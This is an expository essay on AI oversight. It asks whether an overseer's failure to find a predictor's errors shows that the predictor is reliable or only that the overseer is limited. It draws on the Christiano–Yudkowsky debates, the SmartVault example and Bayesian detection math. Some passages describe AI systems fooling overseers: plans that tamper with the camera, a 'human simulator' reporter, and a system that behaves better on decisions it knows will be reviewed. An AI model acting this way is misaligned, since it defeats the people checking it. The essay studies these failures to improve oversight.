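# Whether a predictor is reliable or its overseer merely cannot find its errors

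## What it means to be unable to anticipate a predictor's mistakes

AI alignment is the study of how to make AI systems do what people want. Several proposals in the field rely on a *predictor*, a system that estimates what a human would judge or approve if asked. Other components then act on the estimate. An *overseer*, who may be one person, a team or another system, checks the predictor and decides whether to rely on it. At some point the overseer may find that they can no longer anticipate the predictor's mistakes. Some proposals have the overseer *defer* at that point, either by adopting the predictor's estimate in place of their own or by acting on it without a separate check.

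An overseer may be unable to anticipate a predictor's mistakes for two different reasons. The predictor may have no errors left that anyone could exploit, or the overseer may lack the computing power, tools, access or time to find the errors that remain. Either way, the overseer looks for mistakes and finds none.

### Why predict a human judgement

Human judgement is slow and scarce. In *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, a profile for the Future of Life Institute, Kumar (2016) quotes Christiano, then a doctoral student in computer science at Berkeley, as saying that a careful evaluator could spend several hours on a decision that a machine made in one second. In his project summary on the same page, Christiano warns that human control becomes more limiting and more expensive as AI becomes more capable.

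When people train a question-answering system by scoring its answers, they have to keep scoring because the answers change as the system learns, and they cannot simply reuse the old scores for the next system. Christiano's simplest remedy, described in *Efficient feedback* on the wiki Arbital, is to train a second model, an evaluator, to predict the human scores, and to use its predictions to train the first. AI laboratories now routinely use such a predictor as the "reward model" in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots.

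Christiano took the idea further in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, which concerns systems already in use, such as one that trades assets or operates heavy machinery. Whenever the system needs human feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, for example, 0.001%. It consults a human, who may take hours to answer, only if the coin comes up heads. Either way, it predicts the feedback the human would give on heads and behaves as if the human had given it. A person would see about ten out of a million decisions. Christiano didn't lower the probability to zero because the overseer needs to stay in practice and the predictor needs examples to learn from.

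The coin also protects against a common failure of machine learning, in which a system does well on its training cases and badly in use. Christiano explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that the system makes each decision before anyone knows whether a human will review it. As long as the system cannot predict the coin, the reviewed cases are a random sample of all cases, so they cannot differ noticeably from the rest. Even with this guarantee, a sample of ten will usually miss a failure that occurs once in a million decisions.

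How useful the arrangement is depends on the predictor. Christiano argues on Arbital that with a strong predictor, any failure of the system comes either from the predictor or from something that human oversight would also have let through. A weak predictor will make errors that a human overseer would have caught. He thought that in some settings one could test whether a predictor is strong or weak by recording the circumstances of a decision, having people deliberate about it at length, and comparing how well the AI and an unaided human predicted their conclusion.

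### Epistemic efficiency

The usual term for a predictor whose mistakes you cannot anticipate is "efficient", which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, he defines an agent as efficient, "relative to you, within a domain", if it never makes a real error that you can systematically predict. An agent is *epistemically* efficient if you cannot predict which way its estimates will be biased, and *instrumentally* efficient if you cannot think of a better strategy for achieving its goals than the one it uses.

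Let *e* be the predictor's estimate minus the true value. The predictor is efficient relative to an observer if, for every question in the domain, the observer's expectation of *e* is zero given everything the observer knows, including the estimate. This condition does not limit the size of *e*. A predictor can miss by 30% every time and still be efficient relative to someone who has no idea whether the next miss will be high or low.

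In Yudkowsky's example, a superintelligence estimates the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. We should not assume that it knows the exact number, but we also should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. Any reasoning that led us to expect that error would also be available to the superintelligence, which would correct its estimate. This argument assumes that the agent can always learn a model of the world at least as accurate as any that a human or human institution uses. If the truth were sometimes among the hypotheses we can consider but not among the agent's, we could sometimes make better predictions than it does.

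A commenter on the page recasts this as a short proof by contradiction. Suppose humans could predict some remaining error of a superintelligence. By definition, it is better than humans at predicting such errors, so it could predict this one too. But an AI does not knowingly keep a bias, so it would already have corrected the error. The proof depends heavily on this last premise, and would not apply to a system that had some reason to report a figure other than its best estimate.

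The argument infers from the agent's great ability that we cannot fault its estimates. The reverse inference is invalid, because we may be unable to fault an estimate only because we know too little. Someone who knows no astronomy could not say whether a wild guess at the number of hydrogen atoms was too high or too low, so the guess is efficient relative to that person.

The main analogy is to financial markets. The market can be wrong, and prices can correct sharply, but Yudkowsky holds that no human can reliably and repeatedly predict 10% moves in the shares of S&P 500 companies over one month. He thinks we should be as skeptical of someone who proposes to improve on an efficient agent's estimates as we would be of an uncle who boasts that he foresaw the rise of General Motors.

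The analogy is a good one, but a lone overseer lacks the mechanism that makes a heavily traded price hard to beat. Many well-equipped people search for errors in such a price, and whoever finds one profits by trading it away. Yudkowsky himself points out that when nobody can make money by correcting a company's policy, the company may keep it for years even though many market participants know it is a mistake, and the share price jumps on the day the company drops it. A predictor of human judgements has no traders correcting its errors unless somebody brings them in.

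Yudkowsky's other analogy is chess. He did not regard the chess programs of the time as efficient relative to humanity, since a strong human with enough time might have found a better move. But anyone other than an International Grandmaster with hours to think should assume that the program makes no mistake they can understand as a mistake. If it makes a move they didn't expect, they should conclude that the move is better than they thought or that the one they expected is worse.

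So the same program is efficient relative to the casual player but perhaps not relative to the grandmaster. Efficiency can also depend on how much time the player has. In Kumar's example, an amateur cannot evaluate a better player's move in a few minutes but could understand it after a few hours of study. A claim of efficiency must therefore specify a *reference observer*, the party relative to whom the claim holds, including its compute, its tools, the time it has and what it may inspect. The claim must also specify a domain. A predictor might be efficient relative to its overseer when predicting whether people will find a paragraph clear, yet make gross and foreseeable errors when predicting whether they will find a medical risk acceptable.

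The chess case also conflates two abilities. The definition concerns *anticipating* an error, which means saying beforehand where the predictor will go wrong. But a mistake that you can "understand as a mistake" is one that you can *recognise* once the move is on the board. Many people who could never predict a typist's next slip can spot it on the page. Similarly, an overseer who can no longer anticipate a predictor's errors may still be able to recognise them, which is very useful for oversight.

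### Does anything turn on the threshold?

Christiano was not persuaded that epistemic efficiency matters much as a concept. In the comments under its definition on Arbital, he wrote that he had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depend on it. Being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than them in every way, but the systems under discussion are usually smarter only in some ways. He saw no qualitative change in the safety problem or in economic value when the last human advantage disappears. The only change is in how hard it is for humans to do anything useful. He thought that assuming efficiency even makes the safety problem easier, and as a first step he was willing to assume something like efficiency relative to an average college graduate.

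Yudkowsky defended the concept of efficiency as a short reply to people who expect a powerful AI to believe or do something that a human could improve on. He conceded that efficiency is often a much stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. The two mostly agreed on the logic. In Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, Yudkowsky himself lists efficiency relative to human civilisation as a sufficient but not necessary condition for abilities such as anticipating any tactic that a human has thought of.

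In a more basic complaint under that page, Christiano observed that Yudkowsky often describes the problems of AI safety as hard precisely for agents that are not yet epistemically efficient, especially in predicting human behaviour, but at other times seemed to assume that only extremely powerful agents matter. Christiano wanted methods of control that work across a wide range of abilities. This seems right for predictors of human judgement. A predictor in the middle of that range does better than its overseer on some questions and worse on others, and an overseer who has checked only the first kind will overrate it.

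### The exchange of December 2015

The two men argued over such a predictor in the comments to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, a page about "genies", AI systems that carry out human orders of limited scope and can ask the user questions along the way. Christiano proposed turning any genie that behaves safely with a human involved into a "pseudo-genie". Whenever the original would consult a human, the pseudo-genie does so only with small probability. Otherwise it predicts the human's response and proceeds as if the human had given it.

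Christiano made a weak claim and a strong claim about the result. The weak claim is that the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes an inaccurate prediction or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too. Christiano thought this was obvious, but he granted that it was not obviously relevant, since even the best possible predictor is sometimes inaccurate. The strong claim requires much less of the predictor. It is that if the human behaves sensibly, the pseudo-genie will fail catastrophically only if it makes a prediction that "seems obviously and badly wrong" or the original genie would have failed catastrophically too.

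The strong claim is attractive because a system can avoid obvious blunders without a complete theory of human values. For example, Christiano wrote that a pseudo-genie should not predict that he would give instructions that predictably lead to his own death. He set aside one difficulty, which is that the AI might come to believe it is inside a simulation and therefore make absurd predictions.

In *My weak claim is that the*, a reply to Christiano, Yudkowsky (2015) accepted Christiano's weak claim "so long as nothing goes wrong". For instance, a human who steps in at the hundredth question has not lived through the ninety-nine that the machine answered by prediction, and may respond differently from one who has. Yudkowsky also expected that most genies worth building would be unable to make knowably reliable predictions at the most critical points, so the conversion would fail there.

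His main objection to the strong claim is that whether a prediction is "obviously wrong" depends on who is judging. A human may find a prediction absurd even though it was a perfectly reasonable inference from the data. He asks the reader to imagine ten barrels that the human can look inside but the AI cannot. The first nine hold red balls, and each time the human says "red". The tenth holds white balls. The AI predicts "red", and the human is appalled, because red is nothing like white.

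Suppose the AI starts with no opinion about what share of barrels is red. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a probability of (9 + 1)/(9 + 2), or about 91%, that the tenth barrel is red like the others. Any competent forecaster with the same nine labels would answer "red", so an observer who has only the AI's information can't foresee the error. The human who has looked inside sees white and knows that the AI has only ever been told "red", so she can say what it will answer before it does. The two observers may be equal in intelligence and computing power, since she can foresee the error just by having access to the barrel's contents.

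The barrels stand for the parts of human values that earlier judgements do not settle. However well a system reasons about the first nine answers, the tenth may depend on something about the human that those nine did not reveal. Yudkowsky sees this possible gap between what a human would find objectionable and what a good modeller would expect them to find objectionable as the reason to keep humans in the loop. But at a consultation rate of 0.001%, the coin gives only a one in 100,000 chance that anyone looks into the tenth barrel.

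Earlier in the Arbital thread, Christiano had suggested a partial answer, a classifier for instructions to which the human would object vigorously with 1% probability. After nine red barrels, the predictor's uncertainty is 9%, which is enough to trigger the classifier. But by the same formula, the uncertainty falls below 1% after ninety-nine red barrels, and the classifier would no longer be triggered, whatever the next barrel contains.

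Yudkowsky also worried about errors too small to look like errors. Suppose there is something important that a human would say in about one round of commands out of a hundred. Predicting that it won't be said in any given round is reasonable, and right 99% of the time. But if the rounds are independent, a real human has about a 63% chance of saying it at least once in a hundred rounds, while the pseudo-genie, which always predicts the likeliest response, never says it. An overseer who checks the rounds one by one finds nothing to object to, but the predictor always errs in the same direction, and an observer who looked at the whole series could have foreseen this. Yudkowsky expected Christiano to reply that a good predictor would predict the remark by the hundredth round. He thought a predictor that covered only part of human behaviour might not, and that there might be no final round, only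 a slow decline over a million rounds.

By the end, Yudkowsky mostly agreed with Christiano's project of reducing human involvement, provided that "good enough" prediction meant actual accuracy, not just what was reasonable on past data. It was unclear whether anyone could verify this in time. In a separate Arbital thread, Christiano said that which parts of the learning problem would be hard was an empirical question. Yudkowsky feared that the evidence might not arrive before the critical stage, because a simple system can appear to have learned a concept perfectly when its test problems are the same as its training problems. For example, a system could give nine correct answers about nine red barrels without having learned the concept.

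Suppose an overseer at the tenth barrel reports that they cannot anticipate any mistake by the AI. The report could be true because the overseer has looked inside and knows that the AI can see inside too, in which case the AI will correctly answer "white". It could also be true because the overseer, like the AI, has only the nine labels to go on, in which case the AI will wrongly answer "red". The report describes a relation between the overseer and the AI, so someone who knows only that it is true does not yet know whether the AI's reliability or the overseer's ignorance explains it.

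## Two explanations for finding no errors, and how much the finding proves

If an overseer cannot exploit any of a predictor's errors, this shows only that one observer cannot exploit them. The claim that no observer of any relevant strength could do so is much stronger. Which observers are relevant depends on what is at stake. They might be all the auditors a bank could hire if the system forecasts loan approvals, and they might include hostile governments if it approves designs for power stations. Theoretical computer science has formal ways to specify such a class of observers.

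If the overseer belongs to the class, the stronger claim implies that the overseer cannot exploit the predictor. But the overseer's inability to exploit the predictor does not imply the stronger claim, because a stronger observer can do everything the overseer can and may also be able to exploit errors that the overseer cannot.

When an overseer fails to find exploitable errors in a predictor, exactly one of two explanations must be true. On the *reliability* explanation, nobody in the relevant class could exploit the predictor. On the *limitation* explanation, this overseer cannot exploit it, but somebody better equipped could.

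### The SmartVault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an imaginary building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. Its owner can watch the room through a camera but does not know how to operate the many sensors and actuators, so an AI system operates them. One model predicts what the camera will show next, given the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People watch the predicted footage and judge whether it looks good. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and a search procedure picks the actions with the best predicted result. The second model is a predictor in the sense used here, and the people watching the footage are its overseers.

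Some sequences of actions replace the diamond with a fake, or tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The people see a diamond on its pedestal and judge that it is safe, which is what the predictor forecast.

The predictor made no error if it is supposed to estimate what the human would say, but it made a serious one if it is supposed to estimate whether the diamond is safe. An overseer who shows the footage to more people and compares their verdicts with the predictions will find perfect agreement, because those people make the same mistake as the human.

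For some questions the two targets nearly coincide. When a predictor estimates whether readers will find a paragraph clear, the readers' judgment largely determines the right answer. Christiano and his co-authors chose the diamond because the two targets differ in that case. Anyone can understand what it means for the diamond to be gone, even if they could never follow how it disappeared. Anyone who claims that a predictor is reliable therefore has to specify its target, as well as a domain and a reference observer.

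The search procedure makes the problem worse because it picks whatever looks best, and a plan that fools the camera can look as good as one that stops the thief. Errors may therefore be far more common among the plans the system carries out than among plans in general.

### What the overseer may lack

The SmartVault's overseers could miss the theft for several reasons, and each has a different remedy.

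The overseer may lack *compute*. Christiano and colleagues point out that if a person wrote a text and encrypted it, an equally intelligent observer would need exponentially long to recover it. If the text were the plan for the robbery, the observer would have all the data and still be unable to read the plan.

The overseer may lack the *tools* to find the errors. A good fake diamond looks real on camera and even to the naked eye, but a jeweller with a thermal probe can identify most fakes in seconds.

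The overseer may lack *access* to evidence of an error. A second camera behind the pedestal might show the theft. Access to the video model's internal state might also help, since the model can hardly predict footage from a doctored camera without representing the tampering. The report discusses installing many cameras that watch one another, but raises two objections. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might still defeat the cameras, and the owner would need more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

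The overseer may lack *time*. Suppose a person could eventually think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software. In the report's example, a human operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds a plan around number 9. An observer of the same ability thinks of 12, 90 and 17, finds no sign that anyone used them, and concludes that nobody has tampered with the camera. With enough time, the observer could have checked all hundred. If the observer picks three at random, there is only a 3% chance that number 9 is among them.

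Finally, they may lack *knowledge*. Most of the action sequences are too complicated for the owner to follow. The engineer who installed the actuators might see at once that the fourth step unlocks a back door, while someone who doesn't know what the actuators do could study the same list for a year without noticing.

An overseer can sometimes make up for a lack of one of these with more of another, for example by working longer on a slower computer. But extra time will not help if the overseer's only camera points the wrong way.

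Some misses have none of these causes. A judge hesitating over a borderline case might approve it on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, for no reason that anyone could have known beforehand. A predictor that puts the chance of approval at 60% will often be on the wrong side, but no observer can say in advance when. No one can exploit this irreducible noise, so a count of errors should leave it out. It can be hard to identify, however, because an observer who has the judge's diary may find that decisions that look random to others regularly follow skipped lunches.

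The two explanations concern whether an observer can anticipate errors, but overseers usually check for errors by looking for them in individual outputs. An accountant may know from past totals that a forecaster's cost estimates run 5% low, and so predict the direction of the next error, without being able to fault any single estimate. An overseer who finds nothing wrong in the outputs may therefore still be able to exploit the predictor.

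### The probability of finding nothing

The calculation below is about recognising errors in individual outputs. It uses a low error rate as a rough substitute for having no exploitable errors, because even a predictor that nobody can exploit may sometimes be wrong.

Suppose the predictor makes an error on a fraction *e* of items. When the overseer checks an item that contains an error, they notice it with probability *d*, the *detection rate*. The probability that they catch an error in any one item is then *ed*, and the probability that they find nothing in it is 1 − *ed*. If they check *n* items and the checks are independent, the probability of finding nothing at all is

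(1 − *ed*)^*n*

The error rate and the detection rate enter this formula only as a product. Suppose one predictor makes an error on 1 item in 1,000 and its overseer catches every error. Another makes an error on 1 item in 20 and its overseer catches 1 error in 50. The product is 0.001 in both cases, so if the overseers check the same number of items, they have the same chance of finding no errors. The reliability explanation is true of the first case and the limitation explanation of the second. To tell them apart, the overseer needs separate information about the detection rate, *d*, for example from tests with known errors.

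Given a value for *d*, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) shows how much the finding proves. Let *r* be the probability, before any checks, that the predictor is reliable. Let *e*₁ be the error rate of a reliable predictor and *e*₂ that of an unreliable one. The probability that the predictor is reliable, once *n* checks have found nothing, is

*r*(1 − *e*₁*d*)^*n* / [*r*(1 − *e*₁*d*)^*n* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *e*₂*d*)^*n*]

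Suppose *e*₁ = 0.1%, *e*₂ = 5% and *n* = 200, and the overseer initially thinks the predictor is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so *r* = 0.5.

| Detection rate *d* | Chance of finding nothing if reliable | Chance of finding nothing if unreliable | Probability that it is reliable, after finding nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.9% | 0.004% | over 99.99% |
| 0.1 | 98.0% | 36.7% | about 73% |
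| 0.02 | 99.6% | 81.9% | about 55% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

An overseer who notices every error can be nearly certain that a predictor is reliable after 200 checks that find no errors. One who notices only 1 error in 50 learns almost nothing from the same result, because they would probably have found no errors even if the predictor were unreliable. More checks can make up for a low detection rate, since the strength of the evidence depends mainly on the number of checks (*n*) times the detection rate (*d*). This second overseer would need about 10,000 checks to become as confident as the first is after 200, and an overseer who can't detect any errors would learn nothing from any number of checks.

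The starting probability also matters more when detection is poor. If *d* = 0.1 and the overseer initially gives the predictor a 10% probability of being reliable, 200 clean checks raise that only to 23%. A starting probability of 90% rises to 96%. For an overseer who catches every error, the same checks raise 10% to above 99.9%. Engineers who assess critical software sometimes avoid choosing a single starting probability. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies Bayes' rule to every starting distribution that fits the available evidence and reports the worst result. If the evidence only placed the starting probability somewhere between 10% and 90%, the conservative answer at *d* = 0.1 would be 23%.

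Veterinarians use the same calculation when a country wants to export cattle and must show that they are free from a disease nobody has detected there. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024) describe this as quantifying "the evidence of absence from the absence of evidence" in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection*. Certainty would require testing every animal with a perfect test. Instead, veterinarians choose a "design prevalence", a low rate of infection that they assume if the disease is present, and calculate the chance that their tests would find at least one case. Their formula is one minus the expression above, with the design prevalence in place of *e* and the sensitivity of the test in place of *d*. For an unreliable predictor and an overseer with *d* = 0.1, the formula gives a 63% chance that 200 checks find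 at least one error. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* applies the same reasoning to people, estimating the probability that regions of Nigeria are free of wild polio when surveillance has found no cases.

The veterinary methods usually assume that no false positives remain, because somebody investigates every positive result until they confirm it or rule it out. The calculation for predictors needs the same assumption, because an overseer who mistakes noise for error, or objects to answers that are merely surprising, will report problems even with a reliable predictor.

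### An upper limit on the error rate

A simpler calculation does not require choosing two candidate error rates and a starting probability. It finds the highest error rate at which a clean record has at least a 5% chance. That limit is where (1 − *ed*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *ed* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* checks that find no errors, the overseer can say with 95% confidence that *ed* is at most about 3/*n*, and therefore that *e* is at most about 3/(*nd*).

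Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a good approximation when *n* is above 30. After 200 checks that find no errors, an overseer who notices every error can conclude that the error rate is below 1.5%. An overseer who notices one error in ten can conclude only that it is below 15%, and one who notices one in fifty can conclude only that it is below 75%.

The rule is common in medicine, where investigators may report that no patient in a trial had a serious side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining the results of medical studies, advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. The usual limit of 3/*n* accounts for the number of patients but assumes that the investigators would have noticed every side effect.

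The limit is not very informative when a biased coin sends about ten decisions in a million to a human, as in the previous section. If the human never misses an error and finds none in the ten, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of about 26% on the error rate. If the human notices only a tenth of errors, finding none in the ten places no limit on the error rate.

Rare errors are hard to rule out, even for an overseer who notices every error that occurs. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, Kaur (2026) analyses tests in which people try to make a model produce harmful output. She compares a model that produces it on 0.1% of prompts with one that produces it half as often. If a tester tries 520 prompts, the size of the widely cited AdvBench test set, and none produces harmful output, the odds that the model is the worse one fall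 only to 0.77 times their earlier value. A tester who began by thinking this 50% likely would then think it about 43% likely. Reducing the odds tenfold takes 458 prompts without harmful output if the worse model's rate is 1%, but 46,049 if it is 0.01%.

Arbital gives a financial example. If somebody makes steady money by selling options with a straightforward strategy, an experienced investor suspects that the options will occasionally lose enough to wipe out all the gains. One would expect roughly the same few good years whether or not that suspicion is correct.

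Kaur still counts clean results as evidence. For harms that should turn up on 1% of prompts, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be, because an unsafe model would very probably have failed at least once. For rare harms, she argues that a better search is more efficient than a longer list of prompts. In one of her illustrations, a campaign by skilled testers would succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign would multiply the odds that a model is safe by nine, as would about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure would provide no evidence of safety, however high its success rate.

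### When checks are not independent

The formula treats each check as independent, but real test sets often contain groups of similar items, and a predictor that gets one item in a group right will tend to get the others right too. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of items by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the average size of a group and *ρ* is the correlation within it. If the 200 items come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1, they provide about as much evidence as 105 independent items. For the overseer with *d* = 0.1, the probability that the predictor is reliable drops from 73% to about 63%. Kaur calls putting the corrected number into the formula a rough approximation, but the direction of the effect is clear, because similar items always make a clean record more likely for a given error rate. She also warns that a hundred probes by one expert, each based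 on the reply to the last, make up one trial rather than a hundred.

Small correlations between failures can matter a lot when a reliability claim is ambitious. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), ignoring even the slightest correlation can in the worst case lead to "dangerously optimistic reliability claims".

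The overseer's own misses may be correlated too. A person who does not know about a particular kind of fraud will miss it in the first file and in the two-hundredth. Engineers face this problem in software testing, where they run a program on many cases and count the failures. In *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992) found that the usual analysis is too optimistic if testers do not notice every failure. Testers may still be able to show that failures are very rare, but they cannot necessarily become as confident of this as they like without very strong assumptions about how well they detect failures. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight thought such assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

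More checking may not help, as a variation on the worked example shows. Suppose the overseer thinks there is a 90% chance that they notice all of this predictor's errors and a 10% chance that they are blind to all of them. After 200 clean checks, the probability that the predictor is reliable is 89%, compared with over 99.99% for an overseer who is sure of noticing everything. No number of further clean checks will raise it to 90%. After 1,000 clean checks, it has fallen to 81%, because even a reliable predictor should have made about one error by then, so finding none increasingly suggests that the overseer is blind.

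### When the checked items or the errors differ

A clean record only covers items like those the overseer checked. Kaur gives the extreme case, in which all of a system's failures occur on inputs that the test almost never includes but that make up nearly all of the system's actual use. A clean test then places no limit on the failure rate in use. She also compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries to chatbots and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This shows only that the tests differ from ordinary use; they may still resemble the prompts of real attackers, which they are meant to represent.

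Some failures may occur only once a system is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information. The biased coin deals with this problem well because it samples decisions from actual use. But if a system can tell which decisions a human will review, it may behave better on those, so even a long record without errors may be weak evidence about the rest.

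A clean record also goes out of date. A country that was free from a cattle disease last year may have imported it since, so the veterinary methods can include a probability that the infection has returned. Similarly, retraining a predictor may introduce errors that it did not have when the overseer checked it.

The formula also uses a single detection rate, although some errors are much easier to notice than others. This is harmless if *d* is the average over the errors that this predictor actually makes, but the calculation goes wrong when the overseer measures *d* on one set of errors and applies it to another. Meletis and colleagues describe a severe case. Cattle persistently infected with bovine viral diarrhoea are the main source of infection for other animals, but no current test can detect the infection in an unborn calf. When a herd is tested to show that it has no infected calves,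 born or unborn, the detection rate for the unborn ones is therefore zero, however good the test is for the others.

### Predictors trained on the overseer's approval

The most serious problem for the calculation arises when the overseer's judgements also train the predictor. Training then removes the errors the overseer notices and may leave those the overseer misses, so the detection rate is likely to be lowest for the errors that remain.

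The SmartVault's owner might try to avoid relying on the camera by asking the video model directly whether the diamond is still there. Christiano and colleagues consider training an extra component, the "reporter", to answer such questions. People supply the correct answers in easy cases, where they can tell what happened, and hope that the reporter will also answer honestly in hard ones. The reporter could learn to be a "direct translator", which puts what the video model has inferred into human terms. It could also learn to be a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would believe after seeing the footage and the list of actions.

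The direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in the easy cases, so the training data cannot distinguish them. If the people labelling the data make even one mistake, the data favour the human simulator, because it reproduces the mistake and the direct translator does not. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests that careful labelling could eliminate such mistakes, and mostly sets them aside. It still treats the problem as serious, because training on perfect labels could produce either kind of reporter. A human simulator would be wrong in exactly the hard cases where the camera fools a person. An overseer who had only the same footage and list of actions would agree with it every time, and so would detect none of these errors.

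The effect on the Bayesian calculation can be large. Suppose a predictor initially makes errors on 10% of items. Half of these errors are obvious, and the overseer notices all of them. The other half are subtle, and the overseer notices 1 in 100, so the average detection rate is about 0.5. The developer then trains the predictor on the overseer's corrections until it makes no obvious errors, which leaves an error rate of 5%.

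The overseer now checks 200 new items and has a 90% chance of finding nothing. If they find nothing and still use the old detection rate of 0.5, they will calculate a probability of over 99% that the predictor is the reliable kind, with an error rate of 0.1%, and use the rule of three to put its error rate below 3%. Both conclusions are wrong because the detection rate for the remaining errors is 0.01, which gives a probability of about 52% and no upper limit on the error rate.

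This example assumes that training removes only the errors that the overseer notices. Obvious and subtle errors sometimes have the same cause, such as ignorance of a subject, and a predictor that learns the subject may stop making both. Experiments on models trained on human approval could measure how often this happens. Until the overseer knows how often it happens with their own predictor, they cannot use a detection rate measured before training to work out how many of the remaining errors they would notice.

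## Predictors that no observer of a given strength can fault

Whether a predictor counts as reliable depends on which observers judge it. Computer scientists have worked out how to build predictors that no observer up to a chosen strength can fault, and how large those predictors need to be. Economists and statisticians have studied a related question: whether someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass a test designed for weather forecasters. Both groups found that it can be easy to satisfy an observer without knowing much about the world.

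### Outcome indistinguishability

A program may give a cancer patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. The patient will either survive or not, so that one case can't show whether the figure was right. If the files are detailed enough, no two patients have the same file, so there is no group of matching patients to check it against either. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) proposes a standard that doesn't require checking individual probabilities. Under this standard, outcomes generated from the program's probabilities must look like real outcomes.

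Draw a patient *i* at random, and let *o* be the real outcome, 1 for survival and 0 for death. Let *p*(*i*) be the predictor's probability of survival, and let *õ* be a simulated outcome, which comes from tossing a coin that lands on 1 with probability *p*(*i*). An observer *A* is a program that receives the patient's file and one outcome, real or simulated, and outputs 1 or 0. Given a class of observers and a tolerance *ε*, the predictor is *outcome indistinguishable* if every observer *A* in the class satisfies

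|Pr[*A*(*i*, *o*) = 1] − Pr[*A*(*i*, *õ*) = 1]| ≤ *ε*

The left side is the observer's *advantage*, the difference between how often it outputs 1 on real outcomes and how often it does so on simulated ones. It doesn't matter what a 1 stands for. If the observer outputs 1 nearly as often in both cases, it cannot tell the predictor's simulated outcomes from real ones.

Suppose half of all patients are certain to survive and half are certain to die, but no efficient observer can tell from a patient's file which half the patient belongs to. (An observer is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the length of its input.) No efficient observer can fault a predictor that gives every patient a 50% chance of survival, because none can distinguish the actual outcomes from fair coin tosses. Yet for every patient, the prediction is 50 percentage points away from the true probability.

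A stronger observer could predict every case if each file contained the outcome in encrypted form and the observer had enough computing power to break the cipher. It would output 1 if the outcome it received matched the one it had deciphered. This would happen every time with real outcomes and half the time with simulated ones, so its advantage would be 0.5. It would also know the direction of each of the predictor's errors in advance. Which explanation is true therefore depends on the relevant class of observers, even when the predictor and the patients stay the same. The reliability explanation is true of this predictor if the class contains only efficient observers, but if the class also includes the stronger observer, the limitation explanation is true of anyone weaker.

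The definition averages over all patients, so a predictor can meet it despite rare errors. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and the predictor gives no chance of survival to a group of patients who all survive, but is right about everyone else. If the group makes up one patient in 200, no observer can have an advantage above 0.5%. The predictor therefore meets the definition, even if an observer can list exactly the patients it is wrong about.

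### How cheaply a predictor can pass

Dwork and colleagues build their predictors by repeated auditing. They start with any predictor and search the class for an observer whose advantage exceeds *ε*. If they find one, they use it to correct the predictor and search again.

A short calculation shows why the corrections must end. Let *t*(*i*) be the true probability, and let *c*(*i*) = *A*(*i*, 1) − *A*(*i*, 0), which is always 1, 0 or −1. The observer's advantage is the absolute value of the average of *c*(*i*)[*t*(*i*) − *p*(*i*)]. If that average is above *ε*, adding *εc*(*i*) to every prediction reduces the average squared distance between *p* and *t* by at least *ε*². If it is below −*ε*, subtracting *εc*(*i*) does the same. A predictor that starts at 50% for everyone has an average squared distance of at most 1/4, so it needs at most 1/(4*ε*²) corrections, or 100 if *ε* is 0.05.

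Each correction adds roughly one observer's worth of computation to the predictor. Computer scientists measure computation by *size*, the number of logic gates in a circuit that performs it. If the observers have size *s*, a predictor of size *O*(*s*/*ε*²) can satisfy them all, where the *O* means "at most a constant times". The bound doesn't depend on how complicated the world is, so the predictor would need no more gates even if survival depended on every gene and every meal.

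In the example with the encrypted outcomes, the predictor that starts at 50% needs no corrections. It satisfies every efficient observer by giving the same answer for every patient, which takes no medical knowledge. A weak observer's tests are easy to pass, and a pass is more informative about the observer than about the patients. Dwork and colleagues point out an uncomfortable consequence of their result: one can learn an incorrect model, and no efficient inspection will reveal that it is incorrect.

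### Four levels of access

An observer's strength also depends on what it may inspect. Dwork and colleagues imagine a medical board auditing the survival program and define four levels of access. The table gives a predictor size sufficient to satisfy the board at each level, where *q* is the number of questions the board may ask and *d* is the length of a patient's file in bits.

| Level | What the board may inspect | Size that is enough |
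|---|---|---|
| No access | Files and outcomes | *O*(*s*/*ε*²) |
| Sample access | Also the prediction for each of those files | *O*(*s*/*ε*²) |
| Oracle access | Also predictions for any patients the board asks about | *s* × *q*^(*O*(1/*ε*²)) |
| Code access | Also the program itself | *d*^(2^(*O*(1/*ε*²))), for boards of polynomial size |

The more questions an observer asks, the more the predictor grows in each round of auditing. To correct a predictor using an observer that asks *q* questions, the builder must put about *q* copies of the old predictor into the new one. With ten questions and a tolerance of 0.1, the 25 rounds that the calculation above allows could multiply the predictor's size by about 10²⁵.

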